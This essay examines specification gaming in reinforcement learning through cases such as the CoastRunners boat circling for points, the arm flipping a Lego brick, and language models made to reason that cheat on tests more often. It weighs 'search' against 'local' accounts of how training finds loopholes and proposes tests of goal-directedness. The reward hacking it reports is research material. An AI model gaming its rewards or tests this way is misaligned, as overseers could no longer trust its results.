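# Specification gaming as evidence that outcome reward favors unforeseen routes

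## Outcome reward, unforeseen routes and two ways to read them

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts in a setting such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a programming task. A rule scores the outcome, and a training procedure adjusts the system to do more of whatever went with high scores. Such systems have many times reached high scores in ways that nobody had shown them and their designers did not expect. Some of these surprises were real discoveries, but others earned the score without doing the job, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

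Specification gaming is well documented. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 examples, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since gathered 26 accounts of surprising machine behavior, welcome and unwelcome, most of them told first-hand by the researchers involved. What the examples show about reward is much less clear. Rewarding a result may set off a search for any way of getting it, or training may merely strengthen bad habits that the system was already close to having. These two possibilities lead to different expectations about the next system.

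### Learning from scores and learning from examples

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and assigns a probability to each available action. For a language model, the actions are words or pieces of words. Reinforcement learning starts from an initial policy. A game-playing agent may begin by pressing buttons at random, while a language model can already write fluently because it has learned to predict a vast amount of text. The policy then produces a run from start to finish, called a trajectory, and the run receives a score. OpenAI's tutorial page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the central idea of one common family of methods, which is to raise the probability of actions that lead to a higher return (the total reward of a run), lower the probability of actions that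 lead to a lower return, and repeat.

This basic procedure does not check how a run earned its score. If a run scores well, the update makes the actions in it more likely, including any that contributed nothing. The update comes to favor the useful actions over the others only over many runs. It also cannot directly strengthen a sequence of actions that the policy never tries, because that sequence never earns a score.

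In imitation learning, by contrast, the designer supplies demonstrations, recorded runs by a human or another system, and trains the policy to give a high probability to what the demonstrator did at each step. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025) explains the difference using chess. A system that imitates Magnus Carlsen learns to copy his games move by move, while a reinforcement learner gets its reward when it wins the match, perhaps twenty moves later. The imitator gets a great deal of information because it is corrected at every move, but the correction treats any departure from Carlsen's move as an error, even one that would have won. The reinforcement learner gets one number for the whole game and has to work out from many games which moves mattered, but it is free to win in ways Carlsen never would have. The primer adds that such a learner starts off much weaker and can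 end up much stronger.

The leading language models combine the two methods. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers relied mainly on next-word prediction from 2018 to 2023 and have since shifted toward large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of it. Next-word prediction is a kind of imitation in which the demonstrations are human writing. So when reinforcement learning begins, the model's initial policy already contains many human ways of doing things, including ways of cheating.

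### Outcome rewards and intermediate rewards

An outcome reward scores the result of a run, whatever steps produced it. In the board game Go, for example, the agent receives zero for every move until the game ends, and then something like +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering*, 2025). Rewarding moves for looking good would risk teaching the agent to play attractive moves that lose the game. In programming, the equivalent is a reward for passing a set of tests, with no credit for tidy reasoning.

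The drawback of rewarding only the outcome is that a weak policy may never reach it. If every run scores zero, the scores don't distinguish better runs from worse ones, so the policy can't learn from them. The dungeon game NetHack is an extreme case. Dharna and colleagues note that winning is so rare that rewarding it alone provides no usable signal. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards for steps that ought to lead toward the goal, a practice called reward shaping.

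Shaping can quietly change which policy is best. A result from 1999 by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates, identifies a form of shaping that does not. Let φ be any function that gives each state of the world a number, a sort of height. When action a takes the system from state s to state s′, the designer adds the bonus

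F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It is easiest to see why this is safe when γ equals 1. The bonus for each step is then the change in height, and over a whole run the intermediate heights cancel and leave only the height at the end minus the height at the start. A run that goes round in a circle and returns to the same state collects exactly nothing. Bonuses that lack this form carry no such guarantee, and a system may be able to collect them again and again.

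### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over instead. "Specification" here includes the reward, any intermediate rewards and the choice of training environment, so a robot that exploits a bug in its physics simulator is also gaming the specification. A loophole is a feature of the reward, the task or the environment that lets an unintended route score highly.

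The definition depends on what the designer intended, which cannot be inferred from the score. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, Move 37, the move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that surprised Go experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They write of the solutions along this spectrum that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". They add that an exploited loophole can even be a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to reach its objective. Any account of why training produces exploits should therefore also cover welcome new solutions, since the learning procedure receives only a high score in both cases.

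More recent work applies the term to finished models as well as to training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation function. This includes a chatbot that cheats to pass a test mentioned in its instructions, even though it is not being trained and receives no reward. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* argues for distinguishing such cheating from the exploitation of a faulty reward during training. The two often occur together, but a model might also cheat because sound training made it persistent and that persistence generalized badly. Cheating by a finished model is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of reward than the behavior of a policy that researchers observed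 during training.

### CoastRunners

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark in 2016, while running reinforcement learning experiments in Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The team used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would race well.

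The agent found an isolated lagoon where it kept turning in a large circle and knocking over three targets, timing its circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and travelled the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. OpenAI reports that the loop also scored more than a boat can get by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore the better policy by the measure the team had chosen.

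The loop depended on the layout of the course as well as a careless reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. The loophole came from combining a score that didn't depend on finishing, targets that reappeared, and a stretch of water with three targets close together. Someone reading only the scoring rule could easily have missed it.

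CoastRunners is a poor example of outcome reward, though it is often the first one cited, because the points for hitting targets were intermediate rewards. Krakovna and colleagues classify the case as poorly designed shaping, in which intermediate rewards changed the best policy from racing to circling. If the reward had depended only on finishing, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing. By Ng's result, a circuit that returns the boat and the targets to where they were should earn zero, but this one earned the points for three targets every time. The final score could itself be called an outcome, but the agent received it in increments every few seconds, which makes a loop far easier to learn than a trick rewarded only at the very end. The case does show a policy reaching a high score by a route its designers had not foreseen, but it doesn't show one reaching the intended result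 that way, because the boat never finished the race.

The example also shows how outcome reward differs from imitation. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, because the vast majority of human players try to complete the course and a system that copied them would do the same. This was a prediction rather than an experimental result, though it follows closely from what imitation rewards.

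### The search reading and the local reading

There are two ways to describe how the boat learned its behavior. In one, the training process searched the possible ways of steering until it found the one that earned the most reward. In the other, the boat entered the lagoon by chance, hit a target or two, and became a little more likely to go back. OpenAI's account fits both because it describes the finished behavior but not the course of training.

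The choice between the two descriptions matters more now that reinforcement learning is a large part of how developers build language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was made by giving the first reasoning training with reinforcement learning. Across eight test settings, the second model gamed its task more often than the first in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The increase was much larger on coding tasks, which were common in the training, than on other tasks. The researchers leave open whether the models had practiced similar tricks during training or had generalized from harmless problem-solving.

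On the search reading, rewarding an outcome produces a search that reaches the outcome by whatever route works. Dharna and colleagues lean toward this reading. They describe optimization as able to explore spaces too large or unintuitive for people, without distinguishing a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. In a bolder version, the trained system itself would do the searching and consider alternative routes because of where they lead. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes a claim of this kind, reporting that current models acknowledge the rules of a game in their written reasoning, dismiss the legitimate options and work toward the hack. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) observes that agents often look for another way to cheat when developers close the first. If the search reading is right, the result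 rewarded in training is a better guide to a system's behavior than its past actions are. Designers should then expect loopholes that nobody has listed. Closing one should often send the system to another, and stronger systems should find routes that weaker ones miss. Reaching the same result by different routes is known as equifinality.

On the local reading, training only strengthens loopholes close to what the system already did. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a local improvement procedure because it changes behavior in the situations that the current model gets into. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it deepens the habits that came before it and need not become a goal that the agent pursues. In Rogero's similar account of the early cases,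 simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviors more or less by accident, and training then reinforced them. If the local reading is right, the initial policy matters as much as the reward. Developers could sample a model's behavior before training and see most of the tricks it is liable to pick up. A loophole that the policy never stumbled on would do no harm, however high its reward, and two systems with different starting habits could learn different tricks from the same reward. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) takes broadly this view of language models but adds that training can sometimes extend a model's range, most clearly when developers guide the runs in a structured way.

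"Close" has to mean close to the current policy, which changes during training. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes its learning as the stacking of millions of "micro discoveries", each a small improvement on what the system could already do. A long enough chain of such steps can end far from the initial policy, at a move that no expert had considered. Supporters of the local reading therefore need to explain how far such a chain can go, and supporters of the search reading need evidence of routes that no such chain would explain.

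## What equifinality is, and whether training or the trained system has it

Equifinality means reaching the same end by different routes or from different starting points. Biologists and philosophers have argued about it for more than a century, largely because it looks like a sign of purpose. An animal that gets to its food however the experimenter rearranges the obstacles seems to be after the food. Specification gaming can make reinforcement learning look purposeful too, because high scores have often come by routes that nobody planned. But reinforcement learning involves two systems, the training process that adjusts a policy and the trained policy itself, and one could have equifinality without the other.

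### Sea urchins, iron filings and Romeo

In the 1890s the German biologist Hans Driesch found that fragments of a sea urchin embryo could each grow into a whole animal, and that two fragments joined together grew into a single one. According to the reference website Information Philosopher, this contradicted the theory of preformation, which held that the first cell already contained the organism's entire future development, so half an embryo should have produced half an animal. In lectures published as *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), Driesch applied the word "equifinality" to the way organisms restore lost parts. He argued that no machine could do what the embryo did, and that living things must contain a further factor, which he called entelechy.

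Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general system theory, had a less mysterious explanation. Organisms are open systems, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, and their many parts interact to restore order. He still distinguished them from machines, writing in *General System Theory* (1968) that an automaton can correct for a limited number of disturbances, while an embryo recovers from "arbitrary" ones, an indefinite number that nobody could have foreseen. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, computer models have since made this distinction less clear. His standard is still useful for judging a policy. One that copes with ten kinds of obstacle may have learned ten separate responses, and only a test on an eleventh kind would show whether it can do more.

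The psychologist William James had already described the behavioral side of equifinality in his *Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes at length. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. For the filings "the path is fixed" and whether they arrive depends on accidents, while for Romeo the end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely". James also compares air bubbles, which rise through water and get stuck under an upturned jar, with a frog trapped there, which explores until it finds its way down and around the rim.

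When no wall blocks Romeo and no card blocks the filings, both take the shortest path and arrive. An observer who has only a record of successful runs along an open route therefore can't tell whether a system is like Romeo or like the filings. Most famous cases of specification gaming are records of this kind.

### Plasticity, persistence and the cat at the mousehole

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning wants or intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sums up their approach in two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths, which is very nearly equifinality. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, and so stays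 on course. A hunting falcon meets both conditions because it heads for its prey from anywhere in the field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. A heat-seeking missile meets them too. The definition is attractive because anyone can test a system against it by watching and interfering, without settling what goes on inside.

It also covers odd cases, such as a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever on the side someone releases it. Nagel did not want to call the marble goal-directed, so he added a condition to exclude it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds that condition somewhat obscure. A simple training procedure resembles the marble because it adjusts the policy in whatever direction improves the score from the policy's current position. In a bowl with one hollow, the marble ends up there from every start, but in a bowl with many, it ends up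 in one it can reach by rolling downhill, even if another is deeper. On the local reading, reinforcement learning is like a marble in a bowl with many hollows.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a standard objection to this whole approach. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse appears. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird equally well, and since it catches nothing, no outcome settles which goal it had. The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out. It would have chased the mouse, but, as Scheffler pointed out, it would also have gone for a bowl of cream. Tugby adds a difficulty in the other direction. If the owner had offered the cat some salmon at the moment the mouse appeared, the cat would have ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Adding "unless something gets in the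 way" would exclude such interference, but it makes the definition nearly empty, because it then says only that the cat would reach its goal except when it didn't.

Okasha concludes that actual behavior leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and that a workable account probably has to refer to an inner state that represents the goal. Studying trained policies requires only the more modest conclusion that different goals can produce the same behavior in training. A boat that circles through three targets might be directed at points, at targets, at a certain pattern on the screen, or at nothing beyond its next turn, and its behavior on the training course would be the same in each case. An experiment can separate these possibilities only if it changes one and leaves the others alone.

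### Four claims that the exploits run together

People who say that a reinforcement learner "will find a way" may mean any of the following.

- Route-neutral reward: a run earns the same score whichever route led to the outcome.
- Discovery in training: the training process arrives at routes that nobody demonstrated.
- Rerouting: the trained policy changes to another route within a run when the first one fails.
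- Choice by outcome: the trained policy represents the outcome internally and selects actions because of where they lead.

Route-neutral reward is a feature of the scoring rule, and anyone can confirm it by reading the rule. Discovery in training is part of the policy's history. Rerouting and choice by outcome are things the trained policy can do, and they are what make people uneasy about deploying it.

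To see how much the claims differ, imagine a boat much simpler than the one in CoastRunners. Its policy is a list of 60 steering commands, which it carries out in order and then repeats. It gets no input from the screen. Training starts with a random list, changes a few commands at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After many thousands of changes, the list happens to steer the boat round a lagoon and through three targets, over and over.

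The score counted points regardless of how the boat got them, so the reward was route-neutral. Nobody had shown the boat the loop, so it was discovered in training. On film, the boat's usual course would look like the work of a cunning player, but this boat can't reroute. If a log lay across the loop, the boat would run into it and keep executing its commands, like the filings pressing against the card. If the boat started a little to the left, it would circle through empty water, and it would still circle if the targets were removed. It can't choose by outcome because nothing in its list of commands represents points or targets.

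The real CoastRunners agent may well have been more flexible than this. OpenAI describes the agent timing its turns to the reappearing targets, which suggests that it responded somewhat to what was on the screen, though a list of moves with the right timing could produce the same behavior. OpenAI did not report blocking the lagoon to see what the boat would do.

A system can also reroute without choosing its route by the outcome. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which hunt by making long detours around obstacles, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. This rule is enough to trace out the route, even though the spider appears to scan the terrain and plan before it sets off. So a policy that gets around a wall does something the filings can't, but this doesn't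 yet show that it has an idea of its goal, as Romeo has of Juliet.

### From exploits to outcome-directed search

The argument for the bolder search reading, in which the trained system itself looks for routes, is rarely given in full, but it seems to go as follows.

Premise 1: In the known cases, the score did not depend on the route.

Premise 2: The trained system reached a high score by a route that nobody had demonstrated or expected.

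Premise 3: The training process must therefore have tried various routes and kept this one because it scored well.

Premise 4: A system that comes out of such a process will itself look for routes to a high score.

Conclusion: If people close one route, the trained system will look for another.

The first premise is true of many cases, though intermediate rewards complicate some of them. The published collections record cases of the second, although "expected" can mean several things. The third holds for an agent that began by pressing buttons at random, but it is less certain for a language model, which may have learned about the trick from human writing before reinforcement learning began. In that case, reinforcement learning may have selected the trick without discovering it.

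The cases alone do not establish premise 4. The boat that follows a fixed list of commands satisfies the first three premises but is a counterexample to the fourth. An observer cannot tell from a surprising route or a high score whether training produced a fixed routine or an ability to find new routes. Premise 4 might still be true of many systems. If the course changed on every run, for example, no fixed list would score well, and training would favor a policy that responds to what it encounters. But the support for the premise would then come from the variety in training, and someone would have to show that there was enough of it.

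A weaker conclusion, the modest search reading, avoids premise 4. It holds that if people close one route and resume training, the training process will arrive at another. It does not cover what a finished policy does when it meets an obstacle. The cases don't establish even this weaker conclusion, because they show only that training found one high-scoring route. Whether it would find others depends on whether the current policy ever tries them.

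### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* provides terms for the gap at premise 4. Demski argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two different kinds of thing. A selection process can try many candidates and get feedback on how good each one is, and only its final output needs to be good. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions. A control process gets one pass through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer along a single path using its sensor readings, and every adjustment counts because it can't fly ten paths and keep the best.

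Reinforcement learning usually involves both selection and control, one after the other. Training is mostly selection, since developers don't mind a million bad runs if the final policy is good. Demski says that the field grew out of an interest in agents that learn while every outcome matters, but that people now often use its methods offline to produce effective agents. After training, each run of the policy is a control problem.

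Selection can produce controllers of very different quality. Demski's examples range from a bottle cap through a thermostat, a plant and a guided missile to a chess program. The cap does its job well but has no meaningful sensors or moving parts, so it can't respond if something goes wrong. The thermostat senses a deviation and corrects it. The chess program evaluates many moves and plays the best one, so it is a controller with a selection process inside. The boat with the list of commands belongs near the bottle cap. Rerouting requires at least something like the thermostat, and the chess program is the clearest case of choice by outcome. We can't tell where a policy falls in this series just from knowing that a selection process produced it.

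The distinction also narrows the dispute over training. Demski counts local search, which considers only small modifications of its latest candidate, as selection. A supporter of the local reading can therefore agree that training selects by outcome and dispute only the range of candidates. In Demski's central examples, every option remains available throughout, and a local method just considers fewer of them. In reinforcement learning, the current policy generates the runs, so reinforcing one route changes which routes are compared later. Other routes still exist, but training may never sample them.

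Demski presents selection and control as two clusters of cases and does not claim to define them formally. He also suggests they may be two ways of analyzing the same object. An engineer can study a chess program as a selector among moves, or judge it from outside by whether it wins.

### Four tests of a trained policy

Experiments can test whether a policy can reroute and whether it chooses by outcome. The experimenter first stops all training, so that the policy's parameters stay fixed and any change in behavior comes from the policy itself. The experimenter can then try four things.

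Two of the tests, starting the run somewhere new and blocking the route the policy has learned, come almost directly from James and from the conditions of plasticity and persistence. A third comes from research on animals. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha discusses, wanted to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. In his example, a rat has learned to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive by conditioning. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson's other criterion is that the animal should be able to learn that the reward now depends on a different action. The equivalent test for a trained policy is to move the outcome or make it worthless. The fourth test, which matters most for specification gaming, is to offer a loophole that the policy never encountered in training.

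| Test, with training stopped | A policy made of learned habits | A policy that chooses by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start somewhere new | Succeeds from starts that resemble training, fails from others | Reaches the outcome from most starts within its abilities |
| Block the learned route | Repeats the route or falls back on another practiced one | Finds another route, including ones it has never used |
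| Move the outcome or make it worthless | Carries on as before | Follows the outcome to its new place, or stops |
| Offer a loophole absent from training | Ignores it unless it resembles a practiced trick | Uses it once there is evidence that it scores more |

The local reading predicts the middle column and the bolder search reading predicts the right-hand one. The modest search reading makes no firm prediction about a policy whose training has stopped. To test that reading, the experimenter has to make the same changes and then let training continue. If training searches widely, the score should usually recover by some new route. If the local reading is correct, the score should recover only when the policy already takes the new route occasionally, however much reward that route would bring. The experimenter can check this by counting how often the policy takes the new route before training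 resumes.

Such tests are easy to misread because a policy may have no way to detect the change. If the designers make the targets worthless without changing the screen, even a policy that pursues only points will keep hitting them for a while. A policy may also respond to a sign of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. *Mistakes in action*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, argues that markers for a goal, rather than the goal itself, start and stop an organism's actions. Okasha's example is freshwater plankton, which move up and down in response to light, although they probably benefit from something that goes along with the light, such as avoiding predators. A boat might similarly follow the flash that accompanies each point. To find out, the experimenter would have to present the flash and the points each without the other.

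Failure is also ambiguous, because a policy that stays stuck behind a log may have no goal, or may have one but steer too poorly to reach it. Checking beforehand that the policy can follow the alternative route when given that task directly can help distinguish the two, as can watching how an action ends. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behavior to finish in a meaningful way, such as registering success and moving on, persisting, or giving up coherently. The boat with the list does none of these because it cannot register success or failure.

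Passing a single test isn't conclusive either, as the spiders show. A policy can get round a log by following a rule such as "turn toward the nearest target", which works as long as there are targets. Making the outcome worthless is a stronger test of choice by outcome, because a policy following that rule would keep chasing targets anyway. Okasha thinks Dickinson's requirement of causal learning is too strict for animals, since a creature might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn every new link between action and reward. Passing both the devaluation test and the causal test is therefore good evidence of choice by outcome, but a policy that fails only the causal test may still have a simpler kind of goal.

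To see what outcome reward contributes, the experimenter should also run the tests on the initial policy. A language model has learned from text by people who change their approach when something fails, so it may reroute before reinforcement learning begins. If it reroutes equally well before and after reinforcement learning, the outcome reward did not create the ability. The loophole test needs similar care, because the model may have seen a trick in the text even if the trick never appeared during reinforcement learning.

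### Agents as systems that would adapt

Two groups of researchers have tried to make goal-directedness precise enough to calculate. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider.

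Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that learns of the change and adapts will choose left and keep its 0.70. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right will drop to 0.30.

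Kenton and colleagues turn this into a criterion using causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. The graph has ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and a "mechanism" variable for each of them. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes in response.

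A variable counts as something the agent pursues for its own sake if it passes two checks. First, the decision rule must still respond to changes in the variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut the variable off from everything it affects. Second, that response must disappear when the experimenter cuts the decision off from everything it affects, because the agent then gains nothing by adapting. Getting the cheese passes both checks. The mouse's position is only a means because it fails the first. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse stood, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice.

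By this criterion, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The learned policy is generally not an agent, because once training stops it doesn't adapt to a change in what its actions do. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead uses a definition that depends on whether the finished machine's internal states make sense as beliefs about a decision problem, regardless of how the machine came about.

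The words "in general" allow for exceptions. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because one can tell them, in ordinary language, that the consequences of an action have changed. One can tell a language model the same thing, and if it then acts differently, it has adapted in the relevant sense without further training. Their verdict therefore fits the boat with the list of commands much better than it fits a language model.

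Their guarantee that the method finds exactly the right agents rests on strong assumptions, including that the agent adopts the best available policy after every change. This makes the method hard to use for judging between the search and local readings, which disagree about how well training finds a better policy after a change. If a better loop opens up across the bay and the training process never samples it, the policy stays the same, and the experiment shows no adaptation. A process that adapts to small changes but misses large ones would therefore be classified as an agent in some experiments and not in others.

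### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. Their measure is how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

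The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each result a value. For any U there is a family of model policies πᵦ that pursue it with varying competence. For a single decision, πᵦ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that action). When β is zero the model acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Each model is as random as it can be for its level of success, so that it builds in no assumptions beyond the goal. For a policy π that sees the state s and takes an action d at each step t, with n actions to choose from, maximum-entropy goal-directedness is

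MEG(π) = maxᵦ E[ Σₜ ( log πᵦ(dₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ].

The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the action π took, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it. E is the average over runs of π, and the maximum picks the value of β that predicts best.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model has β = log 2, which makes it go toward the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The model's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess gets log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because β can be negative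 and the measure reflects only how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident.

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, and they enlarged the goal from one square to longer strips along the edges. The policies they measured were optimal each time, but goal-directedness with respect to the true reward fell as the goal grew. When many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at anything. Likewise, if a good share of random behavior would fall into a loophole, finding a policy there is little evidence about its goals.

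The measure also depends on which outcomes the observer tests. If the choice of utility function is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is maximally directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal very little. The score may also be misleadingly low if the policy pursues something nobody has thought to measure.

A more serious limit here is that the measure covers behavior only in the situations the policy actually gets into. If the loop in the lagoon is close to the best way to score, the boat with the list of commands issues nearly the same commands at each moment as a skilled pursuer of points would. It gets a high number even though it would sail straight into a log. A boat that planned the same loop by working out where the points were would get the same number. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest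 that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate real goals from those that merely fit the behavior so far. An observer therefore still has to change the boat's situation, for example by putting a log across the loop, to learn what it would do instead.

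## Three meanings of "unforeseen", tested on the classic cases

In the classic cases of specification gaming, hardly anyone set out to block the route a policy had learned. The researchers were usually trying to get something else to work, so when a policy did something strange, they fixed the reward or the simulator and carried on. The cases survive as stories about surprising routes. Most of those below date from 1996 to 2018 and involve learners far simpler than current language models, but they still shape what people expect reward to do. People who retell them often call the routes "unforeseen", which can mean three different things.

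### Unexpected, undemonstrated and improbable routes

A route is unexpected if the designers did not anticipate it. It is undemonstrated if it appears in none of the demonstrations that the learner received. It is improbable if the initial policy would rarely take it. For a route R, meaning a whole set of trajectories of the same kind, improbability has an exact measure:

P₀(R) = Σ P(τ | π₀), summed over all trajectories τ in R.

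This is the chance that a single run of the initial policy π₀ follows some version of the route. The sum matters because every exact run is improbable. If a policy makes 60 random choices between two buttons, each sequence of presses has a probability of about one in a billion billion, even if nearly all sequences end in the same place.

Only improbability measures how much training changed the learner's behavior, because it compares the behavior before and after training. Whether a route is unexpected depends on the designers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) stresses that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. A designer who had seen more simulators might not be surprised by the same run. A route counts as undemonstrated if it is missing from the examples the learner receives. If the learner receives none, every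 route is undemonstrated, including the one the designers wanted.

One of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected shows how misleading surprise can be. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small wheeled robots with two light sensors and two motors. They set the strength of the connections between sensors and motors with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes randomly altered copies of its candidates, scores them and copies the better ones again. They wanted to know whether the robots would evolve Valentino Braitenberg's classic design, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side and the robot steers toward the light with small corrections. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light instead, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles.

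Watson and Ficici then found that spinning took up an extremely large part of the space of possible connection strengths, while the steering they had expected needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part. A robot with randomly chosen connections would therefore be much more likely to spin than to steer, and anyone who judged distance by surprise would have ranked the two routes in the wrong order. Besides being easier to find, spinning worked better at high speeds and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

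How quickly a search finds a trick is another hint about how far the trick was from the starting point. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the algorithm to need many generations, but it produced suspiciously perfect solutions almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. This surprised Feldt, but the algorithm found the loophole so quickly that it was probably close to where the search started.

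P₀ is a limited measure because a learner can easily cover a long distance if every small step earns a little more reward. P₀ also depends on where runs begin. Someone taking random steps on a staircase is much more likely to reach the top from the second-to-last stair than from the bottom.

### Exploits by learners without demonstrations

The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017). They wanted a simulated arm with nine joints to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their method trained one network to estimate how much reward an action would eventually bring, and moved the policy toward actions with higher estimates. They added random noise to the actions to vary them. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random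 movements almost never stack bricks.

Popov and colleagues therefore added intermediate rewards. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting the brick at least three centimeters, and 1 for stacking it. While designing these rewards, they calculated the lifting reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, so flipping the brick counted as lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues describe this point as the brick's bottom face.

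The evidence for this famous case is one sentence and a video clip. Popov and colleagues do not report how many of their agents flipped the brick or how long they took to learn it. The route was unexpected, but it was probably not very improbable. When lifting was the whole task, the arm's random movements lifted the brick often enough for the agent to learn to lift it, and tipping a brick over is presumably easier than lifting it. Like the loop in CoastRunners, the flip exploited an intermediate reward, so it is not a new way of reaching the rewarded outcome.

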